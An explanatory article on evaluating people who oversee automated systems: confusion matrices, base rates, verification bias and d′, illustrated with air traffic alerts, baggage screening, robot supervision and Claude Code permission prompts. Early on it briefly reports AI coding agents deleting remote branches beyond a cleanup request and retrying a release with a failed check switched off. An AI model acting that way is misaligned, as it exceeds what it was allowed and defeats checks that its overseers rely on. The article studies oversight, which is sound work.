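# Measuring human decisions to intervene in automated systems: true and false positives, misses and base rates

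## The four outcomes of a decision to intervene

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) uses a working definition of human oversight in which one or more people monitor the operation and output of an AI system and intervene when professional judgment, established criteria or the law call for action to reduce a risk. *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), a briefing from the EU's data protection supervisor (EDPS), gives nearly the same definition and warns that adding a human does not by itself lead to better outcomes. An evaluator can measure whether it does in a given workplace by counting how often people intervene when they should and how often they intervene when they should not.

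Air traffic control is an old example. A computer tracks the aircraft on a controller's radar display and raises a conflict alert when it projects that two of them will very soon come closer together than the rules allow. Allendoerfer, Friedman-Berg and Pai (2007), in *Human Factors Analysis of Safety Alerts in Air Traffic Control*, quote the American rule that the controller must then "evaluate the reason for the alert without delay and take appropriate action". That may mean turning one of the aircraft or deciding that nothing needs doing.

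Airport screeners make a similar choice every few seconds. In *Effects of false alarms and miscues of decision support systems* (Huegli, Chavaillaz and colleagues, 2025), professional screeners had 15 seconds per X-ray image to click "OK" or "NOT OK", while simulated detection software drew a red frame around anything that might be explosive. Software developers now make a comparable choice when Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, asks them to approve a command before it runs. Most commands are harmless, but not all. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes an agent that was asked to clean up old branches (parallel versions of the code) and issued a command to delete branches on the remote server. When a check before a software release failed, another agent tried again with the check switched off.

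### The table and its rates

A person intervenes when they stop, overrule, correct or reject what the automated system does. A case requires action if the system is wrong or a hazard is present. Intervening in such a case is a hit, and letting it pass is a miss. If nothing is wrong, intervening is an unnecessary intervention, and leaving the system alone is a correct non-intervention. Correct non-interventions attract no attention, though they are by far the most common outcome in most oversight jobs.

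Statisticians call the table of these four counts a confusion matrix. The one below shows the results for a hypothetical overseer who reviewed 1,000 cases, 20 of which required intervention.

| | Person intervenes | Person does not intervene | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Case requires action** | 14 hits | 6 misses | 20 |
| **Case does not require action** | 49 unnecessary interventions | 931 correct non-interventions | 980 |
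| **Total** | 63 | 937 | 1,000 |

Each of the usual measures is one number in this table divided by another. Most confusion about them is over which number to divide by.

| Measure | Numerator | Denominator | In the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| True-positive rate | hits | all cases requiring action | 14/20 = 70% |
| False-positive rate | unnecessary interventions | all cases not requiring action | 49/980 = 5% |
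| Base rate | cases requiring action | all cases | 20/1,000 = 2% |
| Positive predictive value | hits | all interventions | 14/63 = 22% |
| Negative predictive value | correct non-interventions | all non-interventions | 931/937 = 99.4% |
| Accuracy | hits plus correct non-interventions | all cases | 945/1,000 = 94.5% |

This person intervenes in only 5% of sound cases, yet just 22% of the 63 interventions are necessary, because sound cases outnumber the others by 49 to 1. This imbalance also explains most of the 99.4% negative predictive value, as a case picked at random would be sound 98% of the time.

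The true-positive and false-positive rates are each calculated from one row of the table, so an evaluator can measure them on separate collections of cases. Anthropic did this for the automated classifier it built to approve commands in the user's place. The classifier let through 17% of 52 dangerous actions taken from real sessions and blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions from the company's own staff. Those two figures alone do not give a predictive value, which is calculated from a column and so combines both kinds of case. Predictive values also change with the base rate, even when the overseer's true-positive and false-positive rates stay the same.

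An evaluator needs both rows. *Signal Detection Theory* (Wixted, 2026) gives the example of a memory test in which a participant studies 25 faces, sees the same 25 again, and answers "yes" to every one. The score of 100% is no evidence of memory, because someone with total amnesia who always answered "yes" would score the same. Wixted says it is still surprisingly common for researchers to make the mistake of testing only one kind of item.

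Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), which announced that automated approval would replace manual approval as the default on several plans, reports an experiment in which 1,053 paid testers oversaw an AI agent. Partway through each session, the experimenters replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers blocked it, a true-positive rate of 13.6%. The announcement doesn't report how often the same testers blocked harmless commands, which is the false-positive rate. This omission barely weakens the main finding, because excessive caution can't explain so many misses. If the testers had blocked 90% of the dangerous commands, readers would need the false-positive rate to tell whether the testers were discerning or refusing everything.

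According to the announcement, Claude Code users in general reject 3% of permission prompts. This is an imperfect substitute for the false-positive rate, because these users are different people working on their own projects, and nobody sorted their prompts into harmless and dangerous ones. If nearly all their prompts are harmless, though, their false-positive rate cannot be much above 3%.

Another mistake is to score interventions against the alarm instead of the actual state of the world. Allendoerfer and colleagues examined 607 conflict alerts and found that air traffic controllers made no response to 62% of those in en-route centres, which handle aircraft between airports, and to 44% of those in terminal facilities. Scored against the alerts, every one of these non-responses would count as a miss, but none of the unanswered alerts ended in an operational error, meaning a loss of the required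 separation between aircraft. In 67% of the conflicts they did respond to, controllers had acted before the alert sounded. An alert is itself a judgment about the state of the world and can be wrong, so its hits and errors need a separate table.

### Why accuracy misleads

Accuracy, the share of cases in which the person did the right thing, can be higher for someone who never intervenes than for someone who does. The overseer in the example scores 94.5%. Someone who never intervened would miss the 20 cases requiring action but be right about the other 980, and so score 98%.

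Compared with doing nothing, every hit adds one correct decision and every unnecessary intervention removes one. With 14 hits and 49 unnecessary interventions, the overseer makes 35 fewer correct decisions than someone who never intervenes, which accounts for the difference of 3.5 percentage points. An overseer can therefore be more accurate than someone who never intervenes only if more than half of the interventions are justified, meaning that the positive predictive value is above 50%. That would be an unreasonable standard for a job in which a miss means a collision and an unnecessary intervention means a short delay. Most employers would probably accept 49 interruptions to stop 14 hazards.

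Written as a formula, accuracy is a weighted average of performance in the two rows:

accuracy = base rate × true-positive rate + (1 − base rate) × (1 − false-positive rate)

In the example, accuracy is 0.02 × 0.70 + 0.98 × 0.95 = 0.945. The hit rate on hazards gets only 2% of the weight. If the overseer caught all 20 hazards instead of 14, accuracy would rise by 0.6 percentage points. Cutting the false-positive rate from 5% to 4% would raise it by almost a full percentage point, even though the overseer would still miss 6 hazards.

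Tornado forecasts had this problem in 1884, when Sergeant John Finley began issuing them twice a day for eighteen regions of the United States. He claimed an overall accuracy of 95.6% to 98.6%, according to *Finley (1884) Tornado Forecasts*, a teaching example from CAWCR, an Australian weather research centre. A critic replied that forecasting "no tornado" every time would have been 98.2% accurate. Finley made 2,803 forecasts, 100 of them for tornadoes, according to NOAA, the US weather and ocean agency. By the counting rule above, more than half of those 100 had to come true for Finley's forecasts to be more accurate overall than the critic's.

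The detection software in the screening experiment shows the problem in a milder form. Huegli and colleagues set it to make 91% correct decisions, which they call very realistic for equipment in use at airports. Of the 534 test images, 64 contained a bomb. The software marked 48 of these, a true-positive rate of 75%, and raised false alarms on 32 of the other 470 images. Software that never raised an alarm would have been right about all 470 and scored 88%, only three points lower, while detecting no bombs. The 91% figure also does not show that the software missed a quarter of the bombs.

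### Clashing vocabularies

Several fields arrived at this table separately and named its parts differently.

| Measure | Medicine | Machine learning | Psychology |
|---|---|---|---|
| True-positive rate | sensitivity | recall | hit rate |
| False-positive rate | 1 − specificity | false-positive rate | false-alarm rate |
| Positive predictive value | positive predictive value | precision | no common name |
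| Base rate | prevalence | class balance | base rate or signal probability |

"Sensitivity" is the most confusing term because it has two meanings. In medicine, it means the true-positive rate. *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) uses it in the psychological sense, to mean how well people who check AI outputs can detect errors, separately from how inclined they are to report one. An overseer who stops everything has perfect sensitivity in the medical sense but none in the psychological sense. It is safer to write "true-positive rate" for the first meaning and d′ (pronounced "d-prime"), or discriminability, for the second.

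"False alarm" is also ambiguous. Psychologists use it when a person responds to a signal that was not there, and engineers use it when a device sounds without cause. Both errors occur in studies of people working with alarms. Huegli and colleagues, for example, report one false-alarm rate for the software and another for the screeners. Keeping "false alarm" for the machine and "unnecessary intervention" for the person avoids this confusion. The psychologist's term "correct rejection" is even more confusing here because it means correctly deciding that no signal is present, whereas a developer who rejects an agent's command is intervening.

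Alarm engineers also often quote errors as a share of alarms. *Conflict Alerts and False Alerts in En-Route Air Traffic Control* (Wickens, Rice and colleagues, 2009) reports a "false alert rate" of 47% for 497 conflict alerts. The denominator is the number of alerts, so the figure corresponds to a positive predictive value of 53% and does not measure how often the system sounds when aircraft are safely apart. In the 1,000-case example, the equivalent figure is 49/63, or 78%, which is about fifteen times the false-positive rate of 5%.

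Allendoerfer and colleagues use a still broader category, the nuisance alert, which is valid according to the algorithm but no use to the controller, for example because it comes too late to tell the controller anything new. They estimate that 81% to 87% of conflict alerts are nuisance alerts. This estimate is not comparable with the 47%, because the two figures measure different things.

### From psychophysics to the AI Act

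Wixted traces the ideas behind the table to Gustav Fechner, who proposed in 1860 that how heavy a weight feels varies from one lift to the next because of random noise in the nervous system. The pattern of a person's errors then shows how well they can tell two weights apart. Radar engineers in the mid-twentieth century similarly had to distinguish echoes from noise on a receiver. In the early 1950s, statisticians and psychologists combined these ideas into signal detection theory, which separates a person's ability to tell two states apart (d′) from how much evidence they want before acting (the criterion). Medical researchers adopted the methods for diagnostic tests in the 1970s and 1980s. Human-factors researchers, who study how people work with equipment, applied them to alarms.

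Gaube and colleagues argue that monitoring an AI system can be understood as a signal detection task, in which the overseer gathers cues until there is enough evidence to justify intervening. The table of four outcomes does not show why an overseer failed. Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, hold that an effective overseer needs the power to change what happens, adequate knowledge of the situation, self-control and the right intentions. A miss may come from the lack of any of these, so the table has the same entry for a stop button that does nothing and an operator who wasn't paying attention.

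The law has added a reason to measure. The EU's AI Act makes oversight compulsory for high-risk AI systems, and the current wording, on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, obliges providers to design such systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the overseers must be able to:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it for anomalies, dysfunctions and unexpected performance
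- remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output
- interpret that output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- interrupt it with a stop button or something similar that brings it to a halt in a safe state

Most of this list addresses misses. Only the point about correct interpretation is very relevant to overseers who keep stopping a system that is working properly. The 2026 amendments moved the dates to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems in fields such as employment and migration, and to 2 August 2028 for AI inside products already covered by safety rules, according to *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, a summary by the law firm Cuatrecasas.

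Article 14 sets no error rate. A company could meet its wording with an interface, a training course and a stop button, and still not know whether its overseers catch 70% or 14% of the cases that require action. Langer, Lazar and Baum, in *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, write that compliance checklists are simple but may be ineffective, while empirical testing takes considerable resources. Such testing means filling in the table, and someone must first decide which anomalies, dysfunctions and unexpected performance belong in its top row.

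## Deciding which cases called for action

Before counting anything, an evaluator has to decide which cases required action, what counts as one case, and when an intervention is too early or too late. Two evaluators who decide these points differently can report very different error rates for the same overseer.

### Where the right answer comes from

The usual sources of truth are later outcomes, faults that the evaluator planted, and expert judgment.

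Outcomes can't show whether a successful intervention was needed, even though they seem the most objective standard. Allendoerfer and colleagues define an imminent conflict as one in which two aircraft will lose separation if nobody acts. If a controller turns one aircraft and the two stay separated, the record looks the same whether the turn prevented an incident or was unnecessary. None of the 1,573 conflict alerts the researchers checked against the error database ended in an operational error. They could not tell how many would have without the controllers' instructions, because that would have required an extensive review of trajectories and flight plans.

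Scoring by outcome can make a good overseer look useless. Suppose that in the 1,000-case example, all 14 hits prevented the harm completely and all 6 misses led to harm. The record then shows harm in only the 6 cases where the overseer failed to intervene, so the true-positive rate is 0% instead of 70%, the same as for an overseer who missed all 20 hazards. This scoring also counts the 14 successful interventions as unnecessary.

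Evaluators who plant faults know in advance where they are. In *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention*, Jiang, Sikka and colleagues (2026) asked 27 people to supervise a simulated robot exploring four tunnels. They designed a failure into each run, such as getting stuck in a narrow passage, and replayed a recording so that everyone saw the same behaviour. Participants could intervene once per tunnel by placing a waypoint on the map for the robot to drive to, which ended the session. The researchers later ran the simulation forward from each intervention and compared the area the robot covered with the area it covered without the intervention.

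That comparison provides evidence missing from real operations. The robot covered more ground when experienced and intermediate operators intervened than it did alone. When novices intervened, the difference was not significant. In the third tunnel, the robot did better without help. It was set up to make a wrong choice there at an intersection near the end of the run, and only a few participants recognised and corrected the mistake. Most of the others had probably used their one intervention by then. These results are tentative because only five participants were experienced and the analysis seems to treat each person's four runs as independent, which makes differences look more certain than they are.

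Expert judgment is often the only option for cases from real operations. *Missing values and inconclusive results in diagnostic studies* points out that an imperfect reference standard can bias the results. The bias can be large if hazards are rare. Suppose an expert correctly labels all 20 hazards in the 1,000-case example but wrongly labels 2% of the 980 sound cases as hazards. That adds about 20 cases to the top row. The overseer, who intervenes in 5% of sound cases, will have left about 19 of them alone, and each of these correct decisions now counts as a miss. The measured true-positive rate falls from 70% to about 15/40, or 38%. If the expert and the overseer tend to overlook the same hazards, the overseer looks better than they are. An expert who knows how a case turned out, or whether the overseer intervened, may also judge it differently, so it is better to withhold both facts.

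### What counts as one case

The same behaviour gives different rates depending on whether a case is an action, a session or a period of time. Anthropic's command classifier blocked 0.4% of ordinary actions. If blocks are independent, a session of 26 harmless actions has a 10% chance of at least one wrong block, and a session of 100 has a 33% chance. Anthropic also reports that about 10% of sessions at one customer, Gusto, included a block. That figure is not comparable with the 0.4% because it counts sessions rather than actions and includes justified blocks.

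The unit of analysis should depend on the question. An action is the natural unit for someone who approves commands one at a time, but a session is more useful for finding out how often a job ends in harm. Even a unit that seems obvious may need a counting rule. Controllers responded to 296 of the conflict alerts that Allendoerfer and colleagues analysed, but these responses involved 394 aircraft, because one alert can involve two aircraft under the same controller. The researchers therefore counted each aircraft as a separate "response opportunity", and they counted an alert that stopped and started again as two alerts.

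Continuous monitoring is harder because an hour of leaving a system alone doesn't divide naturally into separate decisions. Suppose a controller makes three unnecessary interventions in an hour. Long-range radar updates every 12 seconds, so counting each update as an opportunity to intervene gives 300 opportunities and a false-positive rate of 1%. Short-range radar updates every 4.8 seconds, which gives 750 opportunities and a rate of 0.4%. Counting by the minute gives 60 opportunities and a rate of 5%. The controller's behavior is the same in all three cases, so the false-positive rate and any measure calculated from it, including d′, depend on an arbitrary choice of interval.

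One solution is to report unnecessary interventions per hour without calling the result a false-positive rate. Another is to create a fixed number of opportunities to intervene. Lees and Lee (2007), in *The influence of distraction and driving context on driver response*, put 64 drivers through a simulated drive of about 27 minutes with 17 traffic events, 5 of which required action to avoid a collision. In the other 12, a driver could correctly do nothing. They scored what each driver did from 5 seconds before the warning sounded, or would have sounded, until 5 seconds after it ended, but did not score what drivers did between events.

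### Early, late and delayed responses

An intervention has to come early enough to work. Allendoerfer and colleagues estimate that it takes at least 20 seconds for a controller to recognise an alert, decide what to do and tell the pilot, and for the aircraft to start responding. They call an alert "hit but late" if the hazard is real but there is no longer time to prevent a loss of separation. Such an alert may still help prevent a collision, so counting it as a plain miss would be too harsh.

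They also describe the opposite problem, "false alert but early". Two aircraft are heading towards the same point, but one is due to turn in 12 seconds. The alert system doesn't know about the turn, so it sounds an alert that waiting would have avoided. A system that looks further ahead gives fewer late alerts but more of these early ones. People who supervise automation face the same trade-off.

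If the scoring window is too narrow, an evaluator can count a reasonable delay as a miss. When a controller's first response to a conflict came after the alert, the median wait was 88 seconds for an instruction and 78 seconds for a traffic advisory. An evaluator who counted only responses within 30 seconds of the alert would score most of these as misses, although no aircraft lost separation. The same window would leave out controllers who acted before the alert, typically by about a minute and a half. In *The Complexity of Signal Detection*, Allendoerfer, Friedman-Berg and Pai (2008) conclude from such cases that traditional signal detection theory does not fully explain controllers' decisions, because controllers act independently of alerts and sometimes wait for more information.

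In the robot study, this affects how the operators compare. Jiang and colleagues set the baseline for intervening at 10 seconds after the robot got stuck at the failure point. Novices intervened significantly earlier than the other groups. Intermediate and experienced operators gave the robot more time to recover, and one experienced operator thought afterwards that waiting even longer might have helped. The novices look quicker if any intervention counts as a hit, but many of their interventions may look unnecessary if only those after the failure count.

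The robot covered more area with the more patient groups, but this doesn't prove that patience was the reason. Experienced operators also placed waypoints that led the robot away from the trouble, while others sometimes sent it on detours. Because all four runs contained a designed failure, no group's false-positive rate can be calculated. That would have required some runs in which the robot paused and then recovered.

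The safest course is to define the time window for a correct intervention before collecting data. The window can open when the first evidence of trouble appears and close at the last moment when an intervention could still help. Interventions before the window are best counted separately, because some will reflect foresight and others luck.

### Hazards that are partly present

The table has only two rows, but many hazards are a matter of degree. *Fuzzy Signal Detection Theory* (Parasuraman, Masalonis and Hancock, 2000) uses a simplified American rule under which two aircraft are in conflict if they come within 5 nautical miles of each other horizontally and 1,000 feet vertically. A controller may reasonably worry about a pair 8 miles apart in busy airspace and ignore a pair 6 miles apart in level flight.

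Their method gives each case a value *s* between 0 and 1 for how far it requires action, and each response a value *r* for how strongly the person responded. A case can then belong partly to several outcomes:

- hit = the smaller of *s* and *r*
- miss = *s* − *r*, or 0 if that is negative
- unnecessary intervention = *r* − *s*, or 0 if that is negative
- correct non-intervention = the smaller of 1 − *s* and 1 − *r*

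In their air traffic example, a collision has an *s* of 1, a separation of exactly 5 miles has 0.9, and one of 7.4 miles has 0.8. Suppose a controller is 90% confident that two aircraft 7.4 miles apart are in conflict, so *r* is 0.9. The table below shows how the case is divided, and what happens if the controller can only intervene fully or not at all.

| Response to a case with *s* = 0.8 | Hit | Miss | Unnecessary intervention | Correct non-intervention |
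|---|---|---|---|---|
| *r* = 0.9 | 0.8 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| *r* = 1 (intervenes) | 0.8 | 0 | 0.2 | 0 |
| *r* = 0 (does nothing) | 0 | 0.8 | 0 | 0.2 |

Each row adds up to 1. Under the ordinary two-way rule, 7.4 miles is not a conflict, so intervening would count as completely unnecessary. The true-positive rate for a set of cases is the sum of the hit values divided by the sum of the *s* values. The false-positive rate is the sum of the unnecessary-intervention values divided by the sum of the 1 − *s* values.

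In oversight, the choice is often just to stop the system or let it run, and the method can then count even the best available response as partly wrong. If *s* is 0.6, the best response is to intervene, yet 0.4 of the case still counts as an unnecessary intervention. Parasuraman and colleagues warn that scores from yes-or-no responses are therefore not comparable with scores from graded ones, and that an overseer who gets more borderline cases will look worse. The *s* values are also partly subjective. Parasuraman and colleagues suggest an alternative that is easier to explain, which is to divide the cases at a cutoff, calculate ordinary rates, then move the cutoff and see whether the conclusion changes. This is probably the better choice for a simple stop button.

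### Acting for the wrong reason

A reviewer might reject an AI agent's code for its clumsy formatting without noticing the security flaw that an evaluator planted in it. This rejection is a hit when measuring how much harm the reviewer prevents, but it is not evidence that the reviewer can find security flaws.

Overseers will sometimes intervene in a hazardous case for a reason unrelated to the hazard. Someone who intervenes in 5% of sound cases would probably intervene for unrelated reasons in about 5% of hazardous ones, or one in 20. An evaluator can ask overseers why they intervened and report two rates. If an overseer intervened in 14 of 20 hazardous cases, but 4 of those interventions had nothing to do with the hazard, the true-positive rate is 70% for stopping hazards and 50% for recognising them.

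It is difficult to tell from records why someone intervened. In the air traffic data, 125 aircraft involved in conflict alerts received an instruction to change course, height or speed, but Allendoerfer and colleagues could clearly link only 18 of these instructions to the conflict. They looked for signs such as a traffic warning in the same message, urgent wording, or the phrase "vector is for traffic". The other 107 might have been routine. Jiang and colleagues asked participants for their reasons after each run, which is more direct, though people can invent a good reason afterwards.

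Recognising a problem is also different from knowing what to do about it. Gaube and colleagues treat monitoring and intervention as separate parts of oversight, each with its own requirements. In the first robot tunnel, novices and intermediate operators intervened but directed the robot into a narrow passage without recognising the difficulty. They would still receive full credit if the score recorded only whether they intervened.

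The person's view of an alarm also matters. Lees and Lee gave one group of drivers false alarms with no visible cause and another group alarms for visible but harmless events, such as an oversized vehicle drifting into their lane and back. In both groups, 5 of 17 alarms were correct, a positive predictive value of 29%. Drivers braked at 82% of the alarms for visible events but only 35% of those without a visible cause. Drivers without a warning system also braked at some of the harmless events, so the traffic explains part of the difference.

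The two systems also had opposite effects later, in situations that did require action. Drivers who had experienced understandable alarms braked more often than drivers with a perfectly accurate system, while those who had experienced inexplicable alarms braked less and swerved more. The latter group also trusted their system less, at 2.5 on a five-point scale against 3.8. With 16 drivers in each group, the sizes of these effects are uncertain, but they are a good reason to record what caused each alarm as well as whether it was right. The study also raises the question of whether slowing down for a drifting vehicle is an unnecessary intervention just because the vehicle later moves back.

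### Checking only the flagged cases

Reviewing every case is expensive, so auditors often check only those in which a person intervened or a system raised a flag. If they check only the 63 interventions in the 1,000-case example, they will calculate the positive predictive value correctly. But all 6 misses are among the 937 cases they didn't check, so the true-positive rate will appear to be 14/14, or 100%. The false-positive rate will also appear to be 100%, because the overseer intervened in every sound case they checked.

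Medical researchers call this partial verification bias. Checking a few unflagged cases reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate* (Cronin and Vickers, 2008) illustrates this with an example in which a scan flags 100 of 500 patients as possibly having cancer, and doctors biopsy some patients from each group.

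| | Flagged by the scan | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | 100 | 400 |
| Patients who have a biopsy | 75 | 40 |
| Cancers found | 50 | 5 |
| Estimated cancers in the whole group | 67 | 50 |

Among patients with biopsies, the scan's true-positive rate is 50/55, or 91%. The last row extends the biopsy findings to all patients, counting two thirds of the 100 flagged patients and one eighth of the 400 others as having the condition. The corrected true-positive rate is 67/117, or 57%, and the false-positive rate falls from 42% to 9%.

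This correction is fragile because each cancer found in the unflagged group represents ten. If the biopsies had found 2 cancers there instead of 5, the corrected true-positive rate would be 77%, and if they had found none, it would be 100%. Standard corrections also assume that the decision to check a case depends only on the test result and other recorded information. The newer methods in *Partial verification bias correction using scaled inverse probability resampling* (Arifin and Yusof, 2025) still rely on this assumption. The assumption would fail if auditors opened unflagged sessions mainly because a customer had complained.

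Using different checks for different cases causes bias too. *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* describes a study of lung scans in which only 57 of 131 patients with normal or nearly normal results had the standard X-ray test for blood clots. For the other 74, the researchers relied on follow-up that showed no sign of a clot. An evaluator does something similar if they send every intervention to an expert panel but assume non-interventions were correct unless someone complains.

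### Anthropic's comparison of flagged sessions

The Claude Code announcement compares manual with automated approval. In May and June 2026, Anthropic examined sessions that its safety pipeline had flagged, all from accounts that had agreed to the use of their data. A model graded each session from 0 to 10 for the severity of any harm, with 7 meaning damage such as deleting rows from a production database. It also graded how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested occurred in 6.3% of flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with automated approval. The gap appeared at every severity level tested, so it did not depend on which of those levels was used as the cutoff for serious harm.

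These percentages are shares of flagged sessions, and the announcement does not report how many sessions of each type the pipeline flagged. Suppose there were 100,000 sessions of each type, and the pipeline flagged 1,000 manual ones and 3,000 automated ones. The flagged sessions would then include 63 with serious harm under manual approval and 72 under automated approval. As a share of all sessions, serious harm found in flagged sessions is higher under automated approval whenever the pipeline flags automated sessions more than about 2.6 times as often as manual ones. There is no evidence that it did, but the published figures do not rule it out. They also omit any harm in sessions that the pipeline failed to flag.

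The figures also don't give a miss rate for either type of approval, because that would require the number of dangerous commands the agent proposed, including those that a user or the classifier stopped. Some commands in manual sessions may never have reached a person, because by June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had created a rule that approved certain shell commands in advance.

Users were not randomly assigned to a type of approval, so the two groups may have been doing different work. Anthropic still recommends personal review for high-stakes changes to production systems. If careful users were already doing this, manual sessions would have included more of the work in which severe harm is possible, and would look worse even if both types of approval were equally good. Automated approval, however, allows longer sessions, which leave more time for something to go wrong. This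 could make it look worse per session, so a comparison per hour of work might favour it even more.

The comparison supports only the conclusion that, among the flagged sessions examined, serious unrequested harm was more common under manual approval. This agrees with Anthropic's controlled experiment, in which the classifier blocked far more of the same dangerous commands than paid testers did, so it is more plausible that the classifier has a real advantage. The comparison does not establish how often either type of approval leads to harm, which Anthropic could estimate by publishing the flag rates and grading a random sample of unflagged sessions of both types. It also does not establish how much harm switching would prevent. Estimating that would require randomly assigning users to one type or the other.

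## Telling apart the ability to spot trouble and the readiness to act

In Anthropic's experiment with paid testers, 86% let a clearly dangerous command through. Some may not have recognised the danger, while others may have thought their suspicion was too weak to justify stopping the agent. Training or a clearer display would help people who can't see the problem. People who see it but hesitate may need a less disruptive way to pause the system, or reassurance that nobody will blame them for an interruption. An evaluator can't work out which kind of help is needed from the true-positive rate alone, but can do so with signal detection theory if they also know the false-positive rate and some assumptions hold.

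### A scale of evidence with a line across it

In *Signal Detection Theory and Methods for Evaluating Human Performance in Decision Tasks*, O'Brien and Feldman apply the theory to operators who judge from instrument readings whether a machine is working normally. In their experiment, each gauge's readings averaged 3 when the machine was normal and 4 when it was malfunctioning. The standard deviation, which measures how far readings typically are from their average, was 1.54 in both states. The two sets of readings therefore overlap heavily, and a reading of 4 often comes from a normal machine.

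An operator with one such gauge has to pick a reading above which to act. Acting on readings above 5 would catch 26% of malfunctions and interrupt a normal system 10% of the time. Lowering the threshold to 3.5 would raise those rates to 63% and 37%, without making the gauge any more informative.

Signal detection theory treats every decision to intervene in this way, even when there is no gauge:

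1. Each case gives the overseer some amount of evidence that something is wrong, such as an odd file name in a command or a robot that has paused for too long.
2. The evidence from sound cases follows a bell-shaped normal distribution. Evidence from cases requiring action follows another, centred higher up the scale, and the two overlap.
3. The overseer intervenes when the evidence exceeds a certain level, the criterion. The true-positive rate is the part of the upper distribution that lies above this line, and the false-positive rate is the part of the lower distribution that does.

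Discriminability, d′, is the distance between the centres of the two distributions, measured in standard deviations. For the single gauge it is 1/1.54, or 0.65. The criterion, c, is the line's distance from the midpoint between the centres. It is positive for an overseer who is reluctant to intervene and negative for one who intervenes readily.

Nobody can observe the evidence inside a person's head, but the two rates are enough to calculate both quantities:

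d′ = z(true-positive rate) − z(false-positive rate)

c = −½ [z(true-positive rate) + z(false-positive rate)]

The function z(p) gives the point on a normal distribution below which a proportion p of the values lies, measured in standard deviations from the average, so z(0.5) is 0, z(0.84) is about 1 and z(0.16) is about −1. In Excel, the function is NORM.S.INV. A rate of exactly 0 or 1 has no finite z-score, so evaluators adjust such rates slightly, for example with the half-count correction in *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026).

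The overseer in the 1,000-case example has a true-positive rate of 70% and a false-positive rate of 5%. Since z(0.70) is 0.524 and z(0.05) is −1.645, d′ is 2.17 and c is 0.56. This d′ means that the two kinds of case are a little over two standard deviations apart for this overseer, and the positive c means that the overseer waits for somewhat more evidence than a threshold at the midpoint would require.

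d′ depends on the task as well as the person, so comparing two people's d′ is fair only if their cases were equally difficult. O'Brien and Feldman calculate that an operator who combined four independent gauges perfectly would reach a d′ of 1.30, twice the value for one gauge. A score of 1.2 on those gauges would therefore be excellent, but the same score on a display with glaring faults might be a sign of inattention.

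### Two overseers on the same curve

Call the overseer in the example A, and suppose that overseer B reviews the same cases but intervenes more readily.

| | Overseer A | Overseer B |
|---|---|---|
| Hits, out of 20 | 14 | 18 |
| Unnecessary interventions, out of 980 | 49 | 184 |
| True-positive rate | 70% | 90% |
| False-positive rate | 5% | 18.8% |
| Accuracy | 94.5% | 81.4% |
| Average of the shares correct in each row | 82.5% | 85.6% |
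| True-positive rate ÷ false-positive rate | 14 | 4.8 |
| d′ | 2.17 | 2.17 |
| c | 0.56 | −0.20 |

A scores better on accuracy and on the ratio of the two rates, while B scores better on the average of the two rows. Under the model, A and B are equally good at telling hazards from sound cases and differ only in how readily they intervene. B catches 4 more hazards but makes 135 more unnecessary interventions. Whether that is better overall depends on how common hazards are and how serious each kind of error is.

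Plotting the true-positive rate against the false-positive rate for every possible position of the line gives a receiver operating characteristic, or ROC, curve. A and B are two points on the same one:

| Criterion (c) | False-positive rate | True-positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1.24 | 1% | 44% |
| 0.56 (overseer A) | 5% | 70% |
| 0 | 14% | 86% |
| −0.20 (overseer B) | 19% | 90% |
| −1.08 | 50% | 98% |

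The curve starts at the bottom left, where the overseer never intervenes, and rises steeply before flattening towards the top right, where the overseer always does. If the overseer couldn't tell the two kinds of case apart, the curve would be a straight diagonal between those corners. A higher d′ bends the curve further towards the top left.

The area under the ROC curve summarises the ability to spot trouble in one number, the probability that a randomly chosen hazardous case gives the overseer stronger evidence of trouble than a randomly chosen sound case. Guessing gives 0.5, and A and B both have an area of 0.94.

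In Anthropic's experiment, the true-positive rate was 13.6%, but the false-positive rate is missing, so d′ and c depend on what rate we assume. If the testers would have blocked 1% of harmless commands, their d′ would be 1.23 and their c would be 1.71, meaning that they had some ability to recognise danger but were extremely reluctant to act. If they would have blocked 10%, their d′ would be only 0.18, meaning that they could hardly tell dangerous commands from harmless ones. Claude Code users reject 3% of prompts overall, and using that figure as a rough substitute gives a d′ of 0.78 and a c of 1.49, which suggests that the testers both had trouble recognising danger and were reluctant to act.

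### When the assumptions fail

The formulas for d′ and c assume that both distributions are normal with equal spread, and that the overseer keeps the line in one place. Equal spread is doubtful in oversight because hazards range from blatant to almost invisible.

Suppose that evidence from hazardous cases has 1.5 times the spread of evidence from sound ones. An overseer who started with A's rates and then simply moved the line would produce these results:

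| False-positive rate | True-positive rate | d′ from the usual formula |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 53% | 2.40 |
| 5% | 70% | 2.17 |
| 20% | 86% | 1.90 |
| 50% | 95% | 1.62 |

This person's ability is the same in every row, yet d′ falls by a third. If a training course made overseers more willing to intervene and moved them from the 5% row to the 20% row, an evaluator could easily conclude, wrongly, that the course had damaged their ability to spot trouble.

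Confidence ratings can reveal whether the two distributions have unequal spreads. The overseer rates each case from 1 (certainly fine) to 6 (certainly wrong) instead of only choosing whether to intervene. The evaluator counts only the 6s as interventions, then the 5s and 6s, and so on, which gives five pairs of true and false positive rates from one session. O'Brien and Feldman explain that if d′ differs between these cutoffs, the spreads are unequal. The evaluator can use the ratings to calculate d_a, a version of d′ that allows for unequal spreads, or the area under the ROC curve. Wixted describes the area as largely free of assumptions about the distributions' shape and often the more robust choice for applied work.

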